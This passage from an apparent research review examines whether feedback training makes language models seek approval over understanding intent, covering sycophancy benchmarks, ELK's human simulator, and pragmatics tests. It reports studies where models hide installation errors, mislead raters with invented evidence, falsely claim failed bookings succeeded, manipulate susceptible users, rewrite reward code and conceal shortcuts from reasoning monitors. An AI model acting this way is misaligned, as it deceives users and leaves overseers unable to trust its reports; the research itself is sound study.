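That bias would not be enough for the machine to win the game by learning the right concept. The rule that best fits the examples is, in Steiner's words, "the things the humans would give as examples". If the person sometimes mistakes a plastic strawberry for a real one, this rule fits better than "strawberries" does. Steiner concluded that a machine with a perfect score would have learned the wrong thing.

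The obvious fix was to have the machine treat each example as a hint from someone trying to communicate, roughly as a machine in an assistance game treats people's actions as evidence of what they want. But the machine would then have to know which part of the world is the person giving the hints, and telling it that would itself require reference. Steiner gave up the idea that reference was a separate skill one could add to a machine that doesn't understand people deeply.

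One way to measure how much raters' mistakes favour the approval rule is to count the bits (yes-or-no facts) needed to write down a rule together with the corrections needed to reproduce the raters' choices. A rule with a shorter total explains the choices better.

Suppose raters make 1,000 comparisons and choose the reply that serves the person's intent in 980 of them. They get the other 20 wrong in a predictable way, always picking praise when the writer sounds nervous. The approval rule can include that habit, so it needs no corrections. The intent rule needs a record of where it fails. With an error rate of 2 per cent, the cost per comparison is:

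−0.02 × log₂(0.02) − 0.98 × log₂(0.98) ≈ 0.141 bits

For 1,000 comparisons, that comes to about 141 bits. The approval rule gives the shorter total unless it takes at least 141 bits more to describe than the intent rule. That is a small difference, about the number of bits a computer uses to store 18 letters of plain text. The saving grows with the data, reaching about 14,100 bits for 100,000 comparisons at the same error rate, while the rule's description stays the same length.

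If the 20 errors are random, as when a rater's finger slips, nothing can predict them. Both rules then need the same 141 bits of corrections, so the shorter rule has the lower total. In an intermediate case, all 20 errors fall among 100 messages from nervous writers, but which of those 100 the raters get wrong is random. A rule that accounts for nervous writers then saves about 69 bits. Mistakes that careful raters share are therefore a bigger concern for developers than random mistakes by careless ones.

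### The direct translator and the human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the best-known version of this argument. It describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, predicts what will happen and what the vault's camera will show. Another part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal information to answer people's questions, such as whether the diamond is still there. The reporter is trained on answers that people give after watching videos.

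The developers hope for a direct translator, a reporter that puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. They might instead get a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. On easy videos, both give the same answers. But if a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so well that no viewer could tell, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

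In a chat model, the counterpart of the direct translator would use the model's own representation of what the writer wants, while the counterpart of the human simulator would predict how a rater will judge the exchange. The parallel is imperfect because Christiano and colleagues deliberately stick to questions with clear answers, such as where the diamond is, whereas Steiner doubts that a person always intended one particular thing.

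Christiano and colleagues see a problem even when the training answers are perfect: "It's not obvious which one gradient descent would find." (Gradient descent adjusts a network in small steps to reduce its errors.) Systematic mistakes in the answers make the problem worse, because only the human simulator can copy them.

One remedy they consider resembles the psychologists' conflict cases. Someone operates the vault and tries to fool the other viewers, then supplies the training answers, knowing what really happened. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer will get these cases wrong. But a reporter could get them right by simulating a more thorough viewer, who checks for every trick a person could think of, and it would still fail on a trick that no person could understand. For a chat model, the equivalent remedy would be to have writers record what they want before they see any replies,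 and to train on that record.

### Where predictable mistakes come from

Some mistakes are predictable because raters can't see everything. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses raters who see only part of what an AI system did. In its main example, the system installs software and the rater reads only a log. If the installation fails, an error message normally appears in the log. But the system can switch off error messages, and then a failure leaves no trace. A rater who finds nothing in the log can't tell whether the installation failed or the system never attempted it. If the rater tends to assume the more innocent explanation, a log with no error message gets a better rating than a log with one, and training teaches the system to hide its errors.

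In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, so the rater suspects the system skipped it. Training then favours long, detailed logs that prove the work was done, although the rater would rather not read them.

Lang and colleagues call the first failing deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that, under certain assumptions, any behaviour learned from such ratings that is not truly the best must show at least one of the two, because the training maximises how good the results look to the rater. The proof does not require the system to intend to deceive.

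Collecting more ratings does not necessarily help. Lang and colleagues also consider a developer who has unlimited comparisons and knows exactly what raters believe when they see each log. Even this developer could not learn from the raters' choices whether they mind the system switching off error messages, because a successful installation looks the same in the log either way. Taking the rater's limited view into account produced the best behaviour in three of four small simulations, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. The raters were also simulated, choosing according to the Bradley-Terry model with mistaken beliefs, and real raters could be wrong in less regular ways.

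A rater who can see everything relevant may still favour replies that agree with the user. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may like a reply that seems supportive, or may share the user's misconception. They conjecture that shared misconceptions have the strongest effect when the same person writes the message and rates the reply. ChatGPT users do both when they click thumbs-up. They also know better than any hired rater what they meant, so the ratings that carry the most information about intent may be the most biased towards the writer's own beliefs. Raters' working conditions could matter too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that prolonged strain may change what raters reward, whether or not a reply agrees with the user, and that a reward model could learn this change.

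### Why the intent rule may still win

The 141 bits matter only in comparison with the difference in length between the two rules, which is hard to measure for a real network. A chat model starts as a base model, so the relevant length is how much preference training has to add for each rule. Using a probe, Kwon found that base models already distinguish what a sender wants. If so, the intent rule may need little more than a connection between that representation and the reply, much as Steiner's Roman needed only a new word for something he already knew.

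However, the same may be true of approval. Base models learn from text full of reviews, compliments and complaints, so they could have an easy-to-use representation of what people like. Christiano and colleagues expect a capable predictor to contain a good model of human behaviour, which a human simulator could reuse.

They do see one reason why direct translation might be simpler. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person reasons, while a translator only has to match concepts. But the more an AI system's picture of the world differs from ours, the longer the translation becomes, while simulating a person gets no harder. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up on proposed solutions, also considers cases where the human simulator is much simpler and faster. This worry is more serious for a system that represents diamonds in terms of atoms than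 for a chat model working out whether a writer wants praise, because intentions are a human concept and the chat model learned about them from human writing.

Christiano and colleagues were also looking for worst cases, so they rejected a training method as soon as they could describe one plausible situation in which it fails. They wanted methods that work however capable AI becomes. Their examples show that training could produce a human simulator, but give little evidence of how often it would. They were fairly hopeful that developers could deal with mistakes in the training answers. Developers could count an answer as wrong only when a person is confident that it is, have another AI system point out what the person may have missed, or recheck the few answers that most influence the result.

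Another reply is that preference training changes a model too little to replace its grasp of what people mean, since the penalty is meant to keep the changes small. This is reassuring about what the model represents but much less so about what it does, because a small change by the penalty's measure can be a large change in behaviour. In the example where flattery rises from 30 to 96 per cent, the trained model has moved only about 1.5 bits from the starting model. It could keep everything it had learned about people's intentions and still answer differently.

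Gradient descent starts with the existing network and strengthens whatever raised the score, so it may not find the rule that fits best or the one with the shortest description. If a reward model already follows the intent rule, it gets 980 of the 1,000 comparisons right, and only the other 20 push it towards anything else. It might then learn a patch for those cases, such as a bonus for praising nervous writers, and otherwise keep following the intent rule. A mixture like this seems more likely than either rule in its pure form. The patch could still do a lot of harm, because the chat model trains against the reward model on many new messages and can get the bonus by praising any writer who sounds nervous.

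Steiner thought the gap between the intended category and the best-fitting rule would appear only once an AI system was very smart and working outside its training conditions. The example of the nervous writers suggests that it could appear sooner, wherever raters share a habit that a model can easily learn. But a model that follows the approval rule still has to understand people. Most raters try to choose the reply that the writer wanted, so predicting their choices usually means working out what the writer meant. Such a model would serve people well except where raters predictably go wrong.

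## How much do trained models seek approval?

If models seek raters' approval rather than follow people's intentions, this should show up where raters predictably make mistakes, such as when a user holds a false belief or defends something they should not have done. Most researchers have looked for this by measuring sycophancy in finished models. Others have trained a model on a flawed reward and examined what it learned, which gives better evidence about causes.

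### Early measurements

In an influential early study, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) tested whether models tailor their answers to the user. In each test, a user describes themselves and their views, then asks a multiple-choice question. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, gave the answer that suited the user more than 90 per cent of the time on questions about philosophy and about research on language technology. Larger models agreed with users more than smaller ones. The amount of RLHF made little difference, and base models, which had none, agreed about as much. Perez and colleagues thought base models might have learned the tendency from online discussions between like-minded people.

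OpenAI's base models, by contrast, showed little or no sycophancy at any size when the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist ran the same test on them in 2023. Two later models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were sycophantic. But OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate highly rated answers, without reinforcement learning, so this result did not clearly point to RLHF as the cause.

The test is also a poor way to distinguish learning what people mean from learning what earns their approval. Its questions are mostly matters of opinion, so agreeing with the user is not an error, and someone who begins by describing their politics may want an answer that fits their views.

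*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found that five chat assistants were sycophantic in several ways, such as giving up correct answers when users challenged them. To see whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers examined pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public preference data. A language model compared the replies on 23 features, and a regression estimated how much each feature raised the chance that the rater would choose a reply. Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors, though raters also tended to favour truthful replies. Some kinds of sycophancy became more common in Claude 2 during reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began.

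### Which stage of training makes models sycophantic?

Many researchers nevertheless came to treat preference training as the main cause of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* by measuring sycophancy after each training stage of three open models with three to eight billion parameters (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3).

They used three tests. In the first, a user disputes the model's correct answer to a maths or medical question, and the model fails if it switches to a wrong one. The second reuses the opinion questions from Perez and colleagues, where 50 per cent would be neutral. The third mostly concerns personal advice, and counts replies that comfort the user, avoid direct guidance or accept the user's premise. These are the average scores of the three models:

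| Sycophantic behaviour | Base model | After imitating good answers | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agreeing with an opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Over-supporting the user | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the sycophancy about opinions and advice was present before preference training began. On factual questions, the models became harder to sway after learning to imitate good answers. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine comparisons (three tests for each of three models), and the average increase in those four was 4.2 points.

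The imitation stage also had 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training. To find out which data was sycophantic, Yang and colleagues recorded how a model's internal activity differed between agreeing and disagreeing with a user, then measured how strongly each dataset produced the "agreeing" pattern. For every model, the four datasets that produced it most strongly came from the imitation stage.

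This weakens the case that preference training makes models seek approval, but doesn't rule it out. Larger chat models that had been through preference training wrote many of the example answers, so the small models may have learned raters' tastes indirectly. In all three models' preference data, the chosen replies also produced the "agreeing" pattern more strongly than the rejected ones. The base models' 72 per cent is hard to reconcile with nostalgebraist's result. Newer base models may have been trained on more chatbot conversations, though a difference in prompts could also explain the discrepancy.

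Raters seem to prefer agreement, but the strength of the preference varies between datasets. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded replies in three public datasets of human choices by how far they validated the user's claims. In Anthropic's data, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5 per cent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, and the two were graded equal in the rest. The gap was slightly smaller in Chatbot Arena, where website visitors choose between two models' replies. It almost vanished in Community Alignment, which gathered choices from people in five countries to study differences in values.

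Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this preference weak and note that it is often strongest where the user is right. Excluding ties, raters in the first two datasets still chose the more agreeable reply about 59 per cent of the time. In the simplified short story example, where training was strong and only two replies were possible, a 60 per cent preference made flattery almost universal. Real replies differ in many other ways, so the effect on a real model should be smaller, but a weak preference isn't necessarily harmless.

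The datasets differ most in the cases where agreeing with the user does the most harm. When users made false claims about morals or relationships, raters favored the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, but favored the less agreeable one by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Raters' preferences therefore depend on who the raters are and what the developer asks them to judge.

### Rates in recent models

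*FIGS* (September 2026) tested eight models, including some of the newest, on 390 conversations in which a good reply would resist the user and 110 in which the user deserved support. With an ordinary prompt, the rate of sycophantic replies in the first group ranged from 26.2 per cent (Grok 4.6) to 64.4 per cent (Gemini 3.8 Flash). Five of the eight models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were sycophantic in about half or more of these conversations.

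Other tests give much lower figures. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to get models to agree when they shouldn't, and tested them on 14 slightly older models. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent, with some Claude models close to zero. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) covers 17 models and reports rates of 40 per cent for the Mistral family, 35 for Qwen, 30 for Gemma, 12 for GPT and 11 for Gemini. The Gemini family can rank among the best or the worst depending on the test and the version, so a single percentage for AI sycophancy would mean very little.

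The tests also give different results on progress. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, more capable models were clearly less sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compares how many considerations a model offers for and against what the user thinks. Every model offered more in favour, and that imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024. These results are compatible if newer models are better at refusing to endorse bad ideas but still lean towards the user's side when discussing them.

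Sycophancy also varies by topic. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* gives rates of 39 per cent for education and 32 per cent for relationships and the workplace, compared with 13 per cent for health and 7 per cent for the environment. The paper speculates that models are less sycophantic where they can rely on a widely shared norm. Anthropic's figures for Claude fit that pattern. The rate for relationships is high, and Willison quotes the company as finding sycophancy in 38 per cent of conversations about spirituality, the highest rate of any subject.

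Bhattacharjee and colleagues came closer to a conflict case by adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message while keeping the claim the same. A profile can't make a false claim true, yet inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by 7 points on average. The rise was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile had almost no effect. Models also agreed inappropriately about 34 per cent of the time with users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, and 14 per cent with users who seemed open to it.

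We would expect these patterns from a model that predicts what will please a particular person. But a long earlier conversation raised the rate by about two points even when it came from a different person, which is harder to explain as tailoring. Some of the effect may come from the personal, sociable tone of the material. The researchers also knew whether each claim was valid but not what training had rewarded in any of the 14 models.

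### Training on a flawed reward

Two experiments from 2024 meet both conditions for a conflict case, because the researchers set the reward themselves and knew independently what a good answer was.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then paid people to judge the answers within a time limit of three to ten minutes. After training, people approved of the answers more often, but the answers were correct no more often than before. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs.

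The models had become more persuasive. They supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and they wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and passed the simple checks people tended to run. This happened because training favoured whatever looked right, even though nobody had rewarded the models for misleading people. Lang and colleagues' software installer came to hide its errors for the same reason.

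These judges had little time, and automatic tests can now catch many of the faulty programs. The experiment also didn't establish whether the models represented the correct answers while arguing for wrong ones, so it shows that approval and correctness can diverge, but not that a model knowingly chose approval.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on feedback that simulated users, played by a language model, gave on each conversation. The settings included booking travel and giving emotional support. The Llama model learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed, and to encourage users who wanted to go back to taking drugs.

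The researchers then made only 2 per cent of users susceptible to this kind of manipulation. The model learned to recognise those users and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. Standard tests of sycophancy barely registered the change. Adding safety training or having another model filter the conversations helped in some cases but made the manipulation subtler in others.

The model clearly used information about people to win approval. A model that ignored its users, like one that praises every manuscript, could not have distinguished the 2 per cent from the rest. However, the researchers designed the susceptible users to reward harmful replies, and real people may do so less consistently.

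The withdrawn GPT-4o update involved real users, but it is much weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI believed that thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably amplified the model's sycophancy, since users sometimes favour agreeable replies, though it also considers a thumbs-down a useful sign that something has gone wrong. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". But it had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. Because OpenAI made these changes together, nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

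The episode is more informative about testing. OpenAI did not check specifically for sycophancy before release, and its small trial measured users' clicks, their choices between replies and how much they used the model. A model that had become better at winning approval would do well in such a trial. OpenAI has since said it will treat faults of this kind as reasons to block a release.

Developers who replace users' clicks with written rubrics can introduce the same bias by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. Under the criteria for social harmony, the judge was supposed to reward replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained one copy of a small Llama model on each rubric and another on a rubric that favoured the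 opposite value. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 per cent in the models trained on the original rubrics and 36.9 per cent in those trained on the opposite ones.

That difference is small, and the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to produce it. With 20 values chosen at random, the effect went in both directions. But the difference was still growing when training stopped, and it appeared for all 20 selected values.

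### Why users reward it

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) examines how often models side with users and how this affects people. The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts where the forum had judged that the poster was. Among replies that took a side, the models affirmed the poster's actions 51 per cent of the time on average. For statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the figure was 47 per cent.

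The Decoder describes one of these disputes, in which somebody hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. In the most popular human reply, the commenter explained that the lack of bins means you should take your rubbish home. GPT-4o described the intention to clean up as "commendable" and the park's lack of bins as unfortunate.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either took their side or did not. People whose side it took afterwards felt 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in somebody else's dispute and read a single reply. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, half of those who had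 received a sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others.

Yet people rated the sycophantic replies about 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. Some called it "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their view. Training on ratings like these would reward behaviour that leaves users worse at settling their disputes. Telling people that a reply came from an AI system made them rate it lower but did not reduce its effect on their judgement.

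The experiments compared support with disapproval. They had no neutral condition because people tended to read "neutral" replies as support. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore reflect a dislike of criticism rather than a liking for flattery.

The researchers also didn't record what participants wanted from the conversation. Someone who describes a quarrel may want comfort, and a model that provides it may have understood them correctly. The Reddit posts are closer to a conflict case, since the posters explicitly asked for a verdict. The experiments suggest which verdict users would reward, but they can't show that the 11 models gave that verdict because training had rewarded it.

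### Can a model learn approval as a general aim?

A model could be sycophantic because it has learned separate habits, such as praising stories and yielding to experts. Or it may have learned a general aim, such as "do whatever the grader likes". The difference matters because a general aim would carry over to situations in which the model was never trained or tested. To tell the two apart, researchers need to test whether the model seeks approval in a way that it knows about but has never been rewarded for using.

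Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) created such a test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They wrote documents describing 52 fictional biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher for including chocolate where it doesn't belong, and trained a model on these documents. They then trained it to exploit all but five of the biases. The finished model also exploited those five, which it had encountered only in the documents.

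This is a conflict case, because a person who asks for a recipe does not usually want unsuitable chocolate in it. It is also good evidence that a model can learn approval as an aim, since separately learned habits would not explain why the model acted on five biases it had not been trained to act on. But Marks and colleagues induced the aim deliberately, to give other researchers something to detect. They gave the model descriptions of what reward models like, then trained it to act on dozens of them. Ordinary preference training does neither so directly, so the experiment shows that such an aim is possible but does not show that chat models usually have one.

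In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) looked for a more gradual kind of generalisation. They trained a model on a series of tasks in which it could earn reward first by agreeing with users' politics and later by more serious cheating. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. It rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about 0.14 per cent, while a model without this training never did so in 100,000. The trained model had evidently developed some general tendency to cheat, but rarely acted on it.

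A model can also learn to satisfy whoever reads its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small training run in which the model's written reasoning also affected its reward. The run did not contribute to any production model.

During the run, the model mentioned shortcuts 61 per cent less often in its reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where training no longer took the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the pressure on its reasoning probably made the model mention shortcuts less.

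Developers want fewer shortcuts, but this training made the model mention them less while it took them more often, so this too looks like a conflict between what people wanted and what training rewarded. A general wish for approval isn't needed to explain it, though, because training acted directly on the model's reasoning and may simply have made certain words rarer.

### Evidence against a single motive

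Different kinds of sycophancy often don't rise and fall together, which is evidence against models having one underlying aim of pleasing people. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer et al., 2025) compared a model's internal activity when it agreed with a false claim, when it praised the user excessively and when it agreed with a true claim. Each behaviour corresponded to a different pattern of activity. The researchers could change one behaviour by strengthening or weakening its pattern, while leaving the others largely as they were.

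Yang and colleagues' comparison of training stages shows the same thing in the models' behavior. Learning to imitate good answers made their models much more supportive of users who wanted advice but less likely to abandon a correct answer. A single motive that grew stronger would have increased both behaviors.

Separate mechanisms could still serve a shared aim, just as a person who wants to be liked may flatter people in one way and defer to them in another. Yang and colleagues also found some overlap between the mechanisms. They took the pattern that distinguished agreeing from disagreeing on opinion questions and strengthened it while the models answered 20 messages of a different kind, each built around a plausible but mistaken belief. On a scale from 0 to 100, sycophancy rose from 23 to 50 in SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 in Tülu 3, but hardly at all in OLMo 3. Sycophancy is most likely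 a set of partly connected habits, which overlap more in some models than in others.

The large differences between models are also evidence that preference training doesn't inevitably produce approval-seeking. Some Claude models almost never agreed inappropriately in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test, although Anthropic also trains its models with feedback.

Less sycophantic models can be more likely to withhold support from users who deserve it. When *FIGS* told the models to put accuracy first, all eight made this mistake more often. The rate rose from 5.5 to 41.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 0.9 to 15.5 per cent for GPT-6-Astra. Grok 4.6, the least sycophantic of the eight, failed to support the user in 26.4 per cent of these conversations even without the instruction. A model that could reliably tell who needed correcting and who needed support would not have to make more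 of one mistake to make fewer of the other. Part of the increase may come from models following the instruction, since being told to be accurate could suggest that the user wants facts rather than comfort.

Training can reduce sycophancy more selectively. In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2023), Wei and colleagues trained Google's PaLM models on extra examples in which a user gives an opinion about a claim, but the opinion has no bearing on whether the claim is true. The models then repeated users' opinions less often, even on questions unlike those in the examples. In effect, the researchers used conflict cases to teach the models to disregard what the user thinks. That is right for a question of fact, but it wouldn't help with the short story, where the model has to work out what the writer wants.

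## How well do trained models infer what people mean?

A model needs to be able to tell what people mean to serve them well, even if it never flatters them. Most tests of this ability use short written scenes with correct answers that researchers set in advance, so a model can't improve its score by pleasing whoever reads its reply.

### What the tests look like

The simplest tests use implicatures, remarks that convey something without stating it. In an example from *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan et al., 2022), one person asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and another answers "I wore gloves". The model has to decide whether that means yes or no.

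*A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) also tested indirect requests and irony. In one scene, a woman sees her husband getting ready to leave, points to a garbage bag that needs emptying and says, "Are you going out?" The model picks one of four explanations. One is that she wants him to take the garbage out, another is that she wants to know his plans, and the other two make less sense. In another scene, two children are fighting in the back of a car and their father says, "Oh, it is so pleasant here." The literal option is that he enjoys listening to them fight.

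False-belief tests check whether a model can track what someone thinks is true, which a listener often has to know to work out what that person means. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) gives the example of David, who stores some wine in the garage and goes out. While he is away, Marta moves it to the fridge. The model has to predict where David will look for the wine. Psychologists call the ability to reason about other people's beliefs and intentions theory of mind.

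An underspecified instruction leaves out something the listener needs. *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes the question "How do I use this?", which makes sense only to a listener who knows what the speaker is pointing at.

### Early results

Ruis and colleagues tested models on 600 implicatures. They wrote out each exchange twice, once ending "which means no" and once ending "which means yes", and checked which version the model rated as more probable. Most of the models could therefore score well without being good at answering questions. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and people averaged 86 per cent.

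Base models scored between 51 and 61 per cent without examples in the prompt. Training models to follow instructions helped much more when each training example had its own instruction. Models trained with one instruction for a whole dataset hardly beat the base models, whereas OpenAI's text-davinci-001 scored 72 per cent and GPT-4 scored 82. GPT-4 reached the human average when the prompt included five examples of step-by-step reasoning. The researchers used six prompts and found no sign that models could guess the answers from particular words in the exchanges.

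OpenAI had not published exactly how it trained these models, so something else, including human feedback, could explain their lead. Two versions of a Cohere model, one with extra training on instructions, give a cleaner comparison. Without examples, they scored about the same (60 and 59 per cent). With five examples in the prompt, the base version scored 65 per cent and the version with extra training scored 75. The version with extra training did just as well when the answers in the examples were random, so the examples had mainly shown it what kind of answer to give. A model can evidently fail such a test because it misunderstands the task rather than what the speaker means.

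Hu and colleagues gave models several possible interpretations of each remark, in shuffled order so that favouring a particular position wouldn't help. The best models were usually right, and when they were wrong they tended to choose the literal meaning, as people did. They were weaker on humour, irony and remarks that deliberately break a conversational rule, such as changing the subject to avoid a question. One of the best, Google's Flan-T5, had been trained on a large collection of tasks without human feedback, so preference training is not necessary for choosing an indirect meaning over a literal one. But success on one test did not guarantee success on another, since a larger version of Flan-T5 had scored only 61 per cent on Ruis and colleagues' implicatures.

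Researchers disagreed more sharply about how well models handle false-belief tests. Michal Kosinski found that language models could pass some of them. When Tomer Ullman made small changes to the stories, models failed questions they had previously answered correctly. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues reported that large commercial models performed about as well as adults. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026), Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn attribute much of the uncertainty to the possibility that test items were in the training data, and to how little companies reveal about their models.

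### Which tests are now close to ceiling?

The best models are almost always right about short scenes like those Hu and colleagues used. In *PILAPS*, Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026) tested eight models on those scenes, on the full set of yes-or-no implicatures that Ruis and colleagues drew from, and on longer exchanges from the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 97.5 per cent on the short scenes in English. The table compares it with another recent model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and with people where figures are available.

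| English test | Gemini 3.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect requests, short scenes | 97% | 93% | – |
| Irony, short scenes | 97% | 80% | – |
| Yes-or-no implicatures | 86% | 66% | 86% |
| Irony, sitcom | 95% | 85% | 85% |
| Broken conversational rules, sitcom | 87% | 65% | 79% |
| Humour, sitcom | 78% | 62% | 66% |

The human figure for implicatures comes from Ruis and colleagues. Their best annotators reached only 92 per cent, partly because some replies are ambiguous and some official answers are wrong, so Gemini is closer to the practical limit than 86 per cent suggests. It also did better than people on the sitcom exchanges, although that test had only 60 items and only ten native speakers took it. Cao and colleagues switched off or minimised the models' built-in reasoning, so the scores may understate what the models can do in normal use.

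Most of the other models did worse than people on the sitcom exchanges and took speakers literally more often. On the Chinese irony items, which came from a sitcom, literal readings made up 76 per cent of the models' mistakes and 15 per cent of people's.

The high scores may reflect memorised answers, since the short English scenes had been online for years. But when Cao and colleagues also had the scenes adapted into Chinese, with different names, idioms and cultural references, Gemini still averaged 94.7 per cent. For the sitcom items, they condensed the setting and replaced the characters' names to make the source harder to recognise. In *PragReST* (2026), a model trained on a modified version of the implicature collection improved on that test but not on others. Memorising one test would therefore not explain Gemini's success on all of them, although Gemini could have seen material from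 several.

*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026), a newer test, leaves more room for improvement. It keeps a question the same and changes the situation around it. When a stern father asks his daughter "Have you done your homework?" while she is playing a video game, he is telling her to stop and do it. When a panicked student asks her classmate the same thing, she is admitting that she hasn't done hers. Many of the wrong options give the question's meaning in another situation, so a model cannot find the answer from the question alone.

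On 67 per cent of 400 difficult items, the best model, OpenAI's o3, chose the interpretation most people preferred. GPT-5 scored 62 per cent, individual people averaged 88, and guessing would have scored 20. Models often read too much into a remark. When an older sibling offered to carry some of a younger one's heavy shopping, a model interpreted this as "You clearly can't handle that by yourself."

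These figures understate how well the models do in ordinary conversation, because Arai and Ren chose items on which models and people disagreed or on which people had rejected the originally intended answer. The figures also predate the newest models. Still, the test shows that a model can detect that a question has a hidden meaning and yet choose the wrong one.

### The same model before and after feedback

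A high score from a finished chat model doesn't show what feedback contributed, so researchers need to test the same model as a base model, after it has learned to imitate good answers, and after preference training. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, using open models whose developers had released a version from each stage. The preference training was DPO, which needs no separate reward model.

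Each item contains a remark and two possible replies. For example, a colleague leaving work on a Friday asks, "Are you going to the gym?" In one reply, the speaker admits to slacking off lately. The other reply is "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both mean yes, but the second is playful. The model has to explain the intention behind one reply and why someone might prefer it to the other. GPT-4.1 scored each explanation out of ten against a reference explanation that GPT-4o had written and three people had approved.

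Base models with seven or eight billion parameters scored about six on average, and models generally scored eight or more after preference training. GPT-4.1 also compared explanations from two stages of the same model and chose the better one. The table shows how often it chose the explanation from the later stage.

| Model | Imitation beat base | Preference training beat imitation | Preference training beat base |
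|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 73% | 80% | 89% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 72% | 77% | 90% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 43% | 92% | 86% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 68% | 55% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 68% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 90% | 89% |

Preference training improved every model's explanations. Learning to imitate good answers improved them in five of the six models, but made the largest OLMo model's slightly worse.

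This is also the test most likely to reward answers that only sound understanding, because preference training teaches a model to write what raters like, and GPT-4.1 is another rater. Yu and colleagues limited the problem by giving every version a prompt designed to help base models answer coherently. They also had two trained people judge a sample, and these people agreed with GPT-4.1 reasonably well. But the human judges in Wen and colleagues' experiment accepted more wrong answers after the model had learned from approval, so people can be misled too. Some of the improvement in the table is probably in how well the models explain themselves.

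A test with fixed answers doesn't have this weakness. Yu and colleagues gave newer base models the implicatures from Ruis and colleagues. The three OLMo 2 models scored between 70.5 and 75.5 per cent, while the much larger GPT-3 had scored only 58. The newer models already had much of the ability that Ruis and colleagues had found only after instruction training. Yu and colleagues credit larger and better collections of training text, though chatbot conversations in that text may also have helped. They report this test only for base models, so it doesn't show how much the later stages of training would have added.

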